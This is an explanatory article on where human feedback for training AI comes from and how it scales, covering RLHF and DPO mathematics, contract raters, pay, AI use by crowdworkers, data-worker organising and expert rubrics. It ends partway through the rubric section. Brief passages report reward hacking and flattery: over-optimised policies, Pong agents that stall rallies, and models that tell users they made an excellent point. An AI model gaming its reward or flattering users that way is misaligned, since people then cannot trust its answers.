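# Sources and scaling of human feedback for training AI systems

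## What human feedback is and how training uses it

Human feedback means the judgements, corrections and examples that people supply and that developers use to train or test an AI model. A large language model, which powers chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text. It learns to write fluently and gains wide knowledge, but the text contains both good and bad answers, and learning to predict it does not teach the model to favour the good ones. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should know about the misconception, but nobody wants it to assert the misconception in half of its replies.

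Developers get human feedback from several groups of people. Companies pay contract raters by the task or the hour, and pay experts, such as doctors or programmers, for their professional knowledge. Volunteers contribute without pay, and ordinary users leave feedback while using a system, for instance by pressing a thumbs-up button.

### The forms feedback takes

The most demanding form of feedback is the example answer. A person reads a prompt (a request a user might type) and writes the reply the model should give. Sometimes the same person also writes the prompt. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on the model of that name, gives an example in which an annotator asked for a poem to help memorise the first ten chemical elements and then wrote it.

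A comparison requires much less of the rater, who sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. People can often recognise a good answer that they could not have written, and Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats this as a core reason why such data works so well. Raters can also rank more than two answers after reading the prompt once. Ranking four answers in effect produces six comparisons, and ranking nine produces 36.

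A rating attaches a score to a single answer, perhaps a number from 1 to 7 or a thumb up or down. One rater's 5 may be another's 6, which can make scores less informative than they seem. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had trouble getting consistent fine-grained scores from people, and their tests on artificial tasks showed that comparisons were almost as useful as scores.

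Comparisons leave out how much better the winner was and why, as *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) points out. The winner may also be a bad answer that was compared with a worse one. Developers therefore tend to collect more than the choice itself. Meta's raters marked each choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI's raters scored answers from 1 to 7 and answered several yes-or-no questions, such as whether the answer made up facts or gave harmful advice.

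In written critiques, raters supply the missing reasons by explaining what is wrong with an answer. Raters can also edit the answer to fix it, which gives a comparison between the edited version and the original. Critiques and edits both take longer than a click. In practice, developers combine different forms of feedback. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how annotators for the social chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger answered fixed questions about a reply, ranked pairs of replies, and rewrote the poor ones.

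A rubric is a written list of criteria, often with points attached, for grading an answer. Writing the rubric is harder than grading with it. For a question about chest pain, a doctor writing the rubric has to decide which warning signs a good answer must mention and how many points each is worth. The grader then only has to check each item.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback, step by step

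In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number called the reward, and shifts toward actions that earn more. In a computer game, the score can serve as the reward, but nobody knows how to write down a formula for a good reply in a conversation. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead fits a model to people's judgements and uses that model's output as the reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF as having three parts: collecting preferences, training a reward model on them, and optimising a policy against the reward model. The policy is the system being trained, seen as a rule for producing answers.

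Training a language model this way usually includes a preliminary step. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, for example, followed the whole sequence to build the InstructGPT models, and about 40 contractors supplied the human data.

Raters wrote good replies to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, to imitate the replies. This method is called supervised fine-tuning.

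**Comparisons.** The researchers then had their models produce four to nine answers to each prompt, and raters ranked the answers. This dataset covered 33,000 prompts, and most of the answers came from the models that had gone through the first step.

**The reward model.** The next task was to turn rankings into a scoring function. The researchers took the fine-tuned language model, removed the final layer that produces words, and had the network put out a single number instead. That number is the score r for a given prompt and answer. What connects scores to choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating strengths from paired contests. It gives the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

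P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. In the same way, chess rating systems use the gap between two players' ratings to predict how often the stronger one wins.

Training adjusts the reward model so that it gives high probability to the choices raters actually made. For each comparison the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

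loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

where log is the natural logarithm. Suppose the reward model gives the first answer 2.0 and the second 1.0. The difference is 1.0, and σ(1.0) is about 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a rater will prefer the first answer. If the rater does, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the rater picks the second answer, the loss is −log 0.27, about 1.31, and training pushes the two scores closer together or reverses them. Overconfidence is expensive. With scores of 4.0 and 1.0 the predicted chance is 95%, and the loss is 0.05 for a correct prediction and 3.05 for a wrong one.

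The formula uses only the difference between scores. Adding 10 to both answers' scores doesn't change the 73%, so a score of 2.0 means nothing by itself, and scores for answers to different prompts can't be safely compared. Nie and colleagues had this problem when they tried to find hard prompts by looking for low average scores, because the scores often reflected things like conversation length.

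The formula also assumes that answers sit on a single scale of quality, but real preferences may not fit one. If most raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no three scores can reproduce the pattern. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that training in such cases still settles on the scores whose predictions come closest to the real preference rates, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs in the data. The developer's choice of which answers to compare therefore affects the scores.

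Meta changed the loss to use its raters' four grades of strength. It subtracted a margin from the score difference, large for "significantly better" and small for near-ties. In the example above, a margin of 1.0 would raise the loss for a correct prediction from 0.31 to 0.69, so the model would have to separate the scores further to reach the same low loss. *Llama 2* reports that the margin improved accuracy on helpfulness, especially where the two answers were clearly different.

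**Reinforcement learning.** The last step needs no new human judgements. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 unlabelled prompts. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (they used proximal policy optimization, or PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. Ziegler and colleagues could therefore train their summarising model for two million such trials with only about 60,000 human judgements.

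There is a catch, which is that the reward model is only an approximation. A policy that trains against it without restraint drifts toward answers that score well and read badly, a failure known as over-optimization. The usual safeguard is a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

adjusted reward = r(A) − β × log[π(A) / π₀(A)]

π(A) is the probability that the policy produces answer A, π₀(A) is the probability under the starting model, and β sets how strict the penalty is. Averaged over the policy's answers, the logarithm is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved. If β is 0.1 and training has made some answer ten times as likely as before, that answer loses about 0.23 from its score. Ziegler and colleagues give several reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy within the range where the reward model is valid, and it preserves variety. In their experiments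 on writing style it also kept the text coherent and on topic, because they had asked raters to judge only the style.

### A method, with many possible sources

These steps are the same whether a contract rater, a surgeon, an unpaid volunteer or a customer made the comparisons, because the loss takes in which answer won, not who chose it. RLHF is a method of using feedback, and the people are the source of that feedback. The two are easy to confuse because the method has "human feedback" in its name. The survey by Jiang and colleagues has separate headings for where feedback comes from, what form it has and how training uses it.

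Feedback can also come from a model or an automatic check. AI feedback is a model's judgement, usually made under written instructions, used in place of a human rater's. Reinforcement learning that uses these judgements instead of human comparisons is called RLAIF. A verifiable reward is a score from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests, without a rater.

The same comparisons can also serve methods other than RLHF. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023 and which needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. They started from a known result: for any reward function, the policy that best trades off reward against the KL penalty has an exact formula. Turned around, that formula expresses the reward through the policy itself:

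r(A) = β × log[π(A) / π₀(A)] + a term that depends only on the prompt

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the last term cancels. Substituting the rest into the reward-model loss gives a loss for the policy directly:

loss = −log σ(β × log[π(winner) / π₀(winner)] − β × log[π(loser) / π₀(loser)])

At the start of training the policy and the starting model are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls as the policy favours the winning answer over the losing one more strongly than the starting model did. On models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as good as RLHF with PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding single-turn dialogues. DPO is also much simpler to run. Nie and colleagues used it for small, urgent fixes to safety and style, and relied mainly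 on reinforcement learning to improve their chat characters.

Developers can also go back to plain supervised training. The simplest version trains the model to imitate the answers that raters preferred. For Llama 2, Meta generated several answers to each prompt, kept the one with the highest reward-model score, and trained the model on it. Developers also use comparisons for testing. Meta held back 1,000 comparisons from each batch to check its reward models, and OpenAI's raters compared finished models with one another.

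### Where the method came from

Researchers had trained small systems on people's rankings and ratings for years before RLHF took its present form. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made the approach work with large neural networks, on simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one, usually in three to five seconds. With 700 of these judgements, the robots learned most tasks nearly as well as systems that had access to the true score. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no obvious scoring formula, using 900 comparisons that they made themselves in less than an hour.

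The reward model reduced the need for human feedback: people judged less than 1% of what the system did, and the model scored the rest. The researchers estimated that 5,000 human judgements for an Atari game would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with roughly $25 for the computing.

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to language, using a version of GPT-2. They trained the model on 5,000 human judgements to continue texts in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and people preferred its output to the untrained model's 86% of the time. The method worked less well for summaries. The model learned to copy whole sentences from the article, probably partly because some raters used copying as a quick sign that a summary was accurate. Three years later, Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to general requests, and raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter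 InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger.

### Why old comparisons lose value

A reward model is trained on human judgments of answers written by a particular model. As training changes the policy, its answers look less and less like the ones raters saw. The reward model's scores are less reliable for these unfamiliar answers, and reinforcement learning pushes the policy toward the ones that are scored too highly. Christiano and colleagues saw this in the Atari game Pong when they gathered all their comparisons at the beginning of training. Some of the resulting players avoided losing points but never tried to score, and repeated the same rally indefinitely.

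Comparisons between weak answers teach a reward model to tell poor from passable, but training an improved policy requires a reward model that can tell good from very good. Anthropic's researchers made this argument in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They kept collecting comparisons on their newest models, mixed them with earlier comparisons and retrained. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting assistants to those trained only on a fixed dataset. Meta similarly collected comparisons in weekly batches and gathered fresh data from its latest model before each new round of tuning, because reward-model accuracy "can quickly degrade" otherwise.

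Nie and colleagues report some of the best figures on how quickly this happens. A reward model whose data ran up to September 2024 agreed with raters on 72.5% of the comparisons in the September batch, but on only 56% to 58% in the October, November and December batches, where chance would give 50%. On the December batch, the November reward model scored 61.9%, and the December model, whose data included that batch, scored 74.2%. Changes in the policy don't explain all of the drop on later batches, since each batch also brought new conversations from a product that was itself changing. The December model still did slightly better on the September comparisons than the September model had, so the old data had not become harmful.

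The same team tested the effect of fresher data on live users, varying the age of the prompts rather than the comparisons. They trained the same starting model twice, once on conversations with the latest version and once on conversations with earlier versions. Compared with the older set, the fresher set raised the amount of engagement among active users by 10.6% and the share of users who engaged by 1.6%.

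Data from a different model causes similar trouble. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a study of how to test reward models, found that results dropped significantly when the reward model had a different base model from the policy or was trained on a different mix of prompts. In *CroCo* (2026), a study of tuning models across languages, a model trained with DPO on another model's answers gained at most 1.7 points and often nothing, while training on its own answers improved it in 10 of 14 settings.

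The benefit of collecting new judgements during training depends on the task. Ziegler and colleagues found that people preferred a summariser that received new judgements throughout training over one that had only the initial batch 71% of the time. New judgements made no difference on the simple style tasks, perhaps because those tasks needed very little data.

Lambert explains that developers use example answers on a base model that has not yet been tuned this way, and that the training only has to imitate a good answer, without contrasting it with anything the current model would write. Example answers can still become less useful as the model improves. Meta stopped collecting them for Llama 2 at 27,540, partly because the model's own answers had become competitive with those its annotators wrote, and went on to gather more than 1.4 million comparisons.

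## Crowdworkers and contract raters

Most of the comparisons used to train the early RLHF models came from contract raters, who don't need a professional qualification. A developer can hire them directly on an open platform. On Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), people pick small tasks from a list and earn a fixed price for each, while on Upwork clients hire freelancers, often by the hour. A developer can instead pay a data vendor, a company that recruits and manages the raters and sells their output.

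Raters may know a vendor by the name of its platform. Scale AI, one of the largest vendors, runs Outlier, and its competitor Surge AI runs DataAnnotation, according to Lambert's 2024 Interconnects essay *Futures of the data foundry business model*. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes John, from Brighton in England, who saw an advertisement for Outlier in December 2024. He was about to start a PhD in literature and wanted extra income.

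### One batch, from order to delivery

Lambert bought comparisons from a vendor while working at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, and describes the process in Interconnects. A buyer's reputation affected whether a vendor would take the order, because vendors wanted well-known AI groups as customers, partly for publicity. A newcomer could have trouble getting data quickly and might end up with a young vendor that relied on orders Scale AI had turned away. The default contract terms often prohibited the buyer from publishing the data, and Lambert had heard several times of vendors that failed to deliver until the customer threatened legal or financial action.

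The buyer and vendor then agree on the instructions, a long document that sets priorities and covers awkward cases. For example, raters need to know whether to choose a more accurate answer over one that is easier to follow, and whether a polite refusal should beat a helpful answer to a slightly risky question. The instructions that OpenAI published for InstructGPT are a well-known example.

Developers also have to choose the people who will apply the instructions. For InstructGPT, OpenAI tested whether candidates flagged the same sensitive content as its researchers, ranked answers in a similar order, and replied well to delicate prompts. For Llama 2, Meta gave candidates four tests, which covered reading, writing and its guidelines, and required them to grade answers much as its own staff did. Tests like these favour people who already share the developer's standards, which partly explains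 any later agreement between raters and researchers.

Buyers had to book raters for mathematics and programming weeks ahead and couldn't easily postpone the work, because vendors scheduled their workforce tightly. Buyers therefore had to have their software, tests and plans for using the data ready before the first delivery.

Hugging Face received its comparisons in weekly batches over six weeks. The first weeks were for calibration, when a buyer reads early judgements, finds where raters have interpreted the instructions differently than intended, and gets this fixed before spending most of the money. The later weeks were supposed to improve the model through repeated retraining.

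Checks continue throughout the work, commonly as attention checks, which are items with a known right answer. In *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), a study in which crowdworkers labelled posts about well-being, every bundle of 30 posts contained three items that told the worker which label to select. The researchers discarded the work of anyone who failed two of the three. Developers also filter the judgements. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic's researchers kept a comparison only if the rater had expressed more than the weakest available preference.

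Lambert's team hoped its model would improve by the fourth or fifth week, but it didn't. The team was training with RLHF on human comparisons for the first time, and its process wasn't ready to turn them into clear gains on its tests. The deliveries of comparisons continued anyway, so in the last weeks raters were comparing answers from models the team had little confidence in.

Meta ran many more rounds for Llama 2. *Llama 2* lists 14 batches of comparisons, which grew from 5,561 in the first to 249,356 in the last. More than half of the total arrived in the final four batches, when the models writing the answers had already been improved several times. Few organisations can afford this. Lambert put the cost of human data for fine-tuning at $10 million or more, and thought that developers probably spent millions on data that never contributed to a final model.

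### How early projects staffed the work

The early projects relied on few people. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork and Scale AI, and its researchers answered the contractors' questions in a shared chat room.

Raters who compared answers from WebGPT, a 2021 OpenAI system that searched the web and answered questions with citations, had a 17-page manual. Each comparison took them about ten minutes because they had to check whether the sources supported the answers. At that rate, 1,000 comparisons take 167 hours, or about a month of full-time work for one person.

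Anthropic took a more relaxed approach for its 2022 assistant. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the researchers invited MTurk workers in the United States who held the platform's "master" qualification to chat with the models. At each of the model's turns, the worker chose one of two replies to continue with, so a typical conversation produced about four comparisons. About 20 workers produced some 80% of the data.

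The researchers read these 20 workers' conversations for sophistication and variety, but didn't check whether the workers chose the right answers. They assumed that people who write well and hold interesting conversations also judge answers well. This method was easy and gave them a list of selected workers for the rest of the project. They never tested the assumption directly, and when they later compared judgements, the workers agreed with the researchers only about 63% of the time.

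The researchers had hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for the lack of strict checking, but only 20 people produced most of the data. Later workers' preferences showed that the models did improve, so a small group with light supervision was enough to build a useful assistant in 2022. But any peculiarities in those 20 people's tastes had a good chance of ending up in the reward model.

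### HelpSteer3, a recent documented case

Commercial developers rarely publish this much about their raters today. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from the chip company Nvidia, is an exception. The team wanted data for two models, one that criticises an answer and one that uses the criticism to revise it.

More than 7,000 annotators from over 80 countries took part. Scale AI recruited annotators for general questions, science and programming, and a second vendor, Translated, recruited them for other languages. The science and programming annotators needed a relevant degree or software engineering experience, so some of them had qualifications close to those of the experts other projects hire. The prompts came from public collections of chatbot conversations, and each prompt had two answers from different AI models.

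Annotators wrote a critique of 50 to 250 words for each answer. Each critique had to begin by rating the answer as not, slightly, partially, mostly or perfectly helpful. Annotators read the two answers in succession and could look at both again before finishing, which discouraged them from being too harsh about small faults. They could search the internet to check facts but were not allowed to use language models.

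Wang and colleagues assigned three to five people to each task. After reading early batches, they decided that a lone dissenter, such as someone who rated an answer slightly helpful when four others rated it perfectly helpful, was usually mistaken. So they kept only the three critiques whose ratings agreed most, and dropped the item from the training data if even those three differed too much. This is an easy way to remove careless work, but it also removes the critique of anyone who alone noticed a mistake, and Wang and colleagues don't report how often that happened.

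A separate group of annotators then edited the answers to fix the problems described in the critiques. Wang and colleagues left out answers that most people had called perfect, which needed no editing, or not helpful at all, which needed a complete rewrite. Many of the early edits were bad because the editors ignored the critiques and changed whatever they thought needed changing. These bad edits shortened the answers by 122 characters on average, while good edits lengthened them by 33. Wang and colleagues suspect that editors found deleting easier than writing.

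The researchers sent the faulty tasks back for rework. They also kept the bad edits and paired them with good ones to teach a model to tell the difference. To check whether an editor had used a critique, they had a language model compare it with the summary of changes that every editor had to write. The finished data contained critiques of 81,642 answers and edited versions of 14,461. Using models trained on this data, Nvidia's system scored 92.7 on Arena Hard, a test of difficult prompts, slightly above OpenAI's o1-preview, which scored 90.4.

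### Pay by the task or by the hour

People paid a fixed price per task can earn more per hour by hurrying. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) paid people $1.25 for an online survey that should take five minutes, or $15 an hour. Someone who clicked through it in one minute would earn $75 an hour.

Comparisons make this problem worse, because a random click picks the better answer half the time and looks like any other click. Anthropic's researchers and workers agreed about 63% of the time, so it would take dozens of double-checked items to tell an honest worker from one who wasn't reading. Requiring a written reason makes carelessness easier to see but raises the cost of each judgement.

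Anthropic paid some workers by the hour and others by the task. The researchers found it easier to reward very good conversations on Upwork, where they could pay by the hour, but MTurk workers produced data much faster and supplied about 80% of it. Pay per task also has to rise when tasks take longer. When Anthropic introduced a slower system that generated many replies and picked the best, workers pointed out that they were completing fewer tasks, and the researchers raised the pay.

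Hourly pay removes the reward for rushing but gives raters a reason to work slowly. Vendors can respond by setting an expected time for each task or by recording what raters do on their screens. A strict time limit pressures raters to rush again, but they can't earn more by doing so.

### Finding good raters and telling them what to do

Recruiting more workers doesn't necessarily produce more usable data. Anthropic tried MTurk's general and international workforce and found considerably lower data quality, based on spot-checks rather than a systematic study. The usual response is to find reliable workers and keep them. Anthropic's researchers invited their selected workers to a Slack channel where they could ask about problems and pay.

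Buyers who go through a vendor often lack direct contact with raters. A rater's question has to go through the vendor to the researchers, and the answer has to come back the same way, while everyone else working on the task keeps guessing. Interconnects relays a report that Scale AI brought dozens of its best contractors together in Austin and Jacksonville, where they spent days rating answers and writing essays. About 50 of those in Austin worked on what they learned was a project for Google's Bard chatbot. Google had also begun to hire annotators directly, which gives a developer more control and avoids the vendor's margin, but means the developer has to manage the workforce itself.

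Even good raters with quick access to the researchers will meet cases that the instructions don't cover. Anthropic told its workers that "lying isn't helpful" and otherwise left them to decide what "helpful" meant. The workers often preferred answers with web links that didn't work. The researchers hadn't expected them to do much fact-checking, and a made-up link looks real until someone clicks it.

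Longer instructions can close such gaps, but raters have to learn them, and no manual covers every case. When the instructions didn't settle a case, OpenAI told the InstructGPT raters to consider which answer they would rather get from an assistant who was trying to help them with the task. The instructions also changed during the project. OpenAI asked raters to put helpfulness first when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final tests. Such changes are sensible, but raters may then have judged two comparisons in the same dataset by slightly different criteria. It's better to discover a gap during calibration, when it affects a few hundred judgements, than in the last batch.

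### Raters who use AI to do the work

When a rater asks a chatbot for the answer, the developer unknowingly pays human rates for AI feedback. By 2024, Interconnects was warning that buyers could no longer be sure a vendor's data was free of language model output.

Evidence that crowdworkers were using language models to do their tasks appeared within months of ChatGPT's release. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked MTurk workers to summarise texts, recorded their keystrokes and ran the summaries through a classifier trained to spot AI writing. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. They didn't assume that the figure applied to other tasks, because summarising is easy to hand to a chatbot.

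Xu and Malkin collected newer figures in July and August 2025. They surveyed 250 people in the United States about drones and privacy, using multiple-choice and written questions, and logged typing, copying, pasting and switching between browser tabs. They suspected AI use if a person copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, pasted something for every written question, or admitted using AI. They ran five versions of the survey, some on MTurk and some on Prolific, a competitor designed for academic research. One version was longer, one asked people not to use AI, and one disabled copying and pasting.

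| Version of the survey | Platform | People | Suspected of using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five minutes | Prolific | 50 | 8% |
| Ten minutes | Prolific | 50 | 2% |
| Five minutes, with a request not to use AI | Prolific | 50 | 0% |
| Five minutes | MTurk | 49 | 83.7% |
| Five minutes, copying and pasting disabled | MTurk | 51 | at least 27.5% |

The choice of platform mattered far more than any other factor. All the participants had approval rates above 98% from earlier work, so a good record on MTurk offered little protection. About 41% of the MTurk group also had closely related internet addresses, which may mean some were working together or running several accounts. On Prolific, the differences between versions amounted to a few people and could easily be due to chance.

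Blocking copy and paste reduced suspected AI use on MTurk, but it also removed Xu and Malkin's main signals for detecting it, so they had to estimate the rate by hand. The data didn't improve. About 29% of the responses were useless, such as "yes" in reply to a question that asked for an explanation. Nearly 14% had no keystroke record, probably because those workers had disabled or altered the tracking code. Xu and Malkin also cite earlier experiments in which banning copying and pasting, or showing the text as an image, reduced AI use but didn't eliminate it.

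Ordinary attention checks are a weak defence against AI use, since a language model can easily follow an instruction to select a particular label. Open questions were more revealing. When the survey asked participants whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected AI users named a scientist or technologist, most often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci. Only one of the other participants did, and the rest tended to name a relative, a friend or a performer.

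Completion time did not help identify the suspected AI users. They took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for the others, although the difference could have been chance. They also did worse on a multiple-choice comprehension question, which 67% of them answered correctly, compared with 91% of the others. Current chatbots answered that question correctly, so the suspected users had probably used AI for the writing and answered everything else carelessly themselves.

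Researchers who buy free-text responses from crowdworkers often don't know how many are AI-generated. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected such responses, and 44 said they had seen AI-generated ones. They mostly recognised them by style, which only catches workers who don't try to hide their use of AI. About one in seven of the 44 had kept the AI-generated responses in their data without treating them differently.

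All of these measurements concern written text, and no one has shown that they carry over to comparisons. A rater who asks a chatbot which answer is better and then clicks on it leaves no pasted text to detect. Copying the prompt might still reveal the chatbot use, but taking a screenshot wouldn't. However, raters have less reason to use a chatbot when the task takes only a click. The risk is probably highest where the judgement is hard and the pay is low, for instance when a rater has to check a long technical answer.

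Developers and researchers therefore combine several defences. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* prohibited AI use, blocked known browser agents (AI systems that operate a web browser on their own) and flagged anyone who selected and copied an item's text. The paper acknowledges that no protocol could rule out AI use completely. Browser agents weren't widely available when Xu and Malkin ran their survey. When they later tested agents from Anthropic, Google and Perplexity, the agents often identified themselves as AI and refused surveys meant for people. Raters could still choose tools that are less likely to do so.

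### Waiting, time limits and training

Some poor work comes from the way companies organise the job. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA, part of the Communications Workers of America) and the advocacy group TechEquity, presents a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and interviews with 15. Both organisations campaign for better conditions, and 160 responses give only a rough guide to a workforce that nobody has counted properly. The survey's percentages are still some of the best figures available on American data workers.

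The median wage was $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. Two-thirds of respondents also spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks to appear, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they got paid when no tasks were available. For someone on the median wage and hours, eight unpaid hours of waiting a week would lower the real rate to $11.76 an hour. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance.

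The same survey gives reasons to worry about the quality of the data. More than half of the workers who had an expected time for each task felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. And 87% said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. Workers in that position can guess, skip the checking or ask a chatbot. AWU-CWA and TechEquity don't measure the effect on accuracy, but a developer can't expect raters to spend ten minutes checking sources if they have five minutes per task.

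Pay also affects who stays. Contractors can move to a competitor, so Lambert expected growing demand to raise their earnings more than the vendors' profits. The survey shows little sign of this for ordinary raters, though vendors such as Mercor pay professionals far more. When an experienced rater leaves, the vendor has to familiarize someone else with the instructions. Raters may also lose interest in doing the job well if they believe they are training AI to replace them, as 36% of those surveyed did.

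### The complaints against Outlier

Developers want proof that a real and qualified person did the work, so vendors collect data about their workers. On 27 October 2026, the Vienna privacy group noyb challenged this practice in five complaints against Scale AI under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. It filed two with the authority in Austria and one each with those in France, Italy and the Netherlands. noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* reports that Outlier has more than 900,000 freelancers.

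In its complaints, noyb alleges that Outlier tracked workers with advertising and analytics tools, put them through repeated biometric identity checks by a company called Persona, and didn't answer when they asked for their own data (Rijo, 2026, *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*). *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that one worker's record of network traffic from May 2026 showed connections to trackers associated with LinkedIn, Google and several analytics companies. It also reports that, according to the French complaint, a tool called Fullstory logged cursor movements and keyboard input, and sent network requests every few seconds.

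Scale AI called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate". The company told Reuters, according to EconoTimes, that it discloses its practices and requires workers' consent. It said it uses the tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and pay people accurately. A spokesperson also said that some projects use a separate program to record time and screen activity, and that workers opt in and switch it on themselves. No regulator has ruled on the complaints.

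Some of this monitoring has an obvious purpose. Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes to find AI-written responses, and identity checks make it harder for one person to run several accounts. Scale AI's reasons don't explain as well why LinkedIn or Facebook would need to receive any data, a point noyb's lawyer pressed. Consent is also difficult, because a worker who refuses an identity check may lose access to the work.

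### Data workers organise

Contract raters usually work alone, often for a customer whose name they don't know, and confidentiality clauses can stop them from discussing the job. This makes it hard for them to compare pay or report bad instructions together. Some have organised anyway. In *Organizing Across Borders*, Kinyua, the president of the Data Labelers Association, describes how a group of data labellers in Kenya founded it in response to poor working conditions.

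A new initiative, Data Workers United, aims to connect such groups across countries. More than a hundred people joined its online launch in late November 2026, according to *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte* (Dachwitz, 2 December 2026). Workers from countries including Argentina, Brazil, Kenya, Germany and the United States run it with the DAIR Institute, a research collective, and Superrr, a Berlin non-profit. Its funding comes from a philanthropic organisation in the network of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam.

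At the launch, workers asked for more recognition, and one from the United States objected to the common belief that data workers are poorly educated, since many have university degrees. A worker from Venezuela advised people without a local group to start by talking to others and collecting information. Over the next two years, the initiative plans to offer training, organise exchanges between workers and support them in labour disputes. It hopes to hold a global congress in autumn 2027.

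## Professional experts and grading rubrics

Contract raters can judge whether an answer is clear, but most can't judge whether a drug dose is safe or a clause would hold up in court. This mattered less when chatbots made obvious mistakes. As models improved, their ordinary answers became about as good as those general raters could write. Meta had largely reached that point in 2023, when it stopped collecting example answers for Llama 2. A growing share of the remaining mistakes took professional knowledge to spot.

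Asking professionals to compare answers solved only part of the problem, because a comparison doesn't record the reasons for the choice. The Verge's *Feeding the machine* (2025) describes models that learned easy tricks, such as telling users they had made an excellent point, rather than harder skills like checking facts against reliable sources. Even when experts did the judging, the answers often just sounded more expert, and models that passed bar exams still invented case law.

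AI training has worked better for programming because programming has verifiable rewards, so a model can try many solutions and learn from the ones that pass their tests. Most professional work cannot be checked this way. No program can establish that a legal brief is persuasive or that a market analysis is sound. Developers therefore set out to create tests for such work. Dzieza (2026) reports in *You Could Be Next* that they have together paid billions of dollars to professionals of all kinds to write exact criteria for good work.

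### How experts make a rubric

Dzieza interviewed more than 30 people who do this work. One of them, Katya, had been a journalist and then a content marketer until AI automated much of that job. After an interview with an AI called Melvin, she joined a project run by the vendor Mercor, where hundreds of people each wrote a request that someone might make to a chatbot, then the ideal reply, and then a detailed checklist of what made the reply ideal. Each task took several hours, and other workers reviewed the results.

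Some projects split the job further, with different people writing rubrics, grading the rubrics, writing ideal answers, and using the rubrics to score a model's attempts. Some experts also explain every step they took to reach the ideal answer, in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself, so that a model can learn the reasoning as well as the result.

Developers often want rubrics only for requests that their model can't yet handle, which workers call "stumpers". If a model's answers already meet every criterion, they all get full marks and training has nothing to reinforce. But stumpers get harder to write as models improve. A linguist told Dzieza that he had been submitting three or four rubrics a week, but by late 2025 the model could find the right papers on any obscure theory or Indigenous language he asked about. He then struggled to finish even one a week, and the project ended.

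The most elaborate projects build a fictional workplace. Mercor gives a team of bankers, lawyers or consultants email accounts, calendars and chat apps. It asks the team to produce a hundred or more documents for an invented business problem, such as a mining company deciding whether to enter the data-centre business. A second team uses the documents to write tasks that a model fails when working in the simulated office, then writes the rubrics and ideal answers.

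Writing rubrics takes a lot of expert time. Workers told The Verge that spending ten hours or more on a single rubric was not unusual, and people in the industry said that developers order tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics for one training run. At $100 an hour, a ten-hour rubric would cost $1,000 in pay alone, and 100,000 of them would cost $100 million.

### Turning points into a reward

Once the rubric exists, a language model can do the grading, so the expert doesn't have to read the millions of answers that a policy produces during training. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, a study from Scale AI, calculate the reward for an answer as a weighted sum:

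r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

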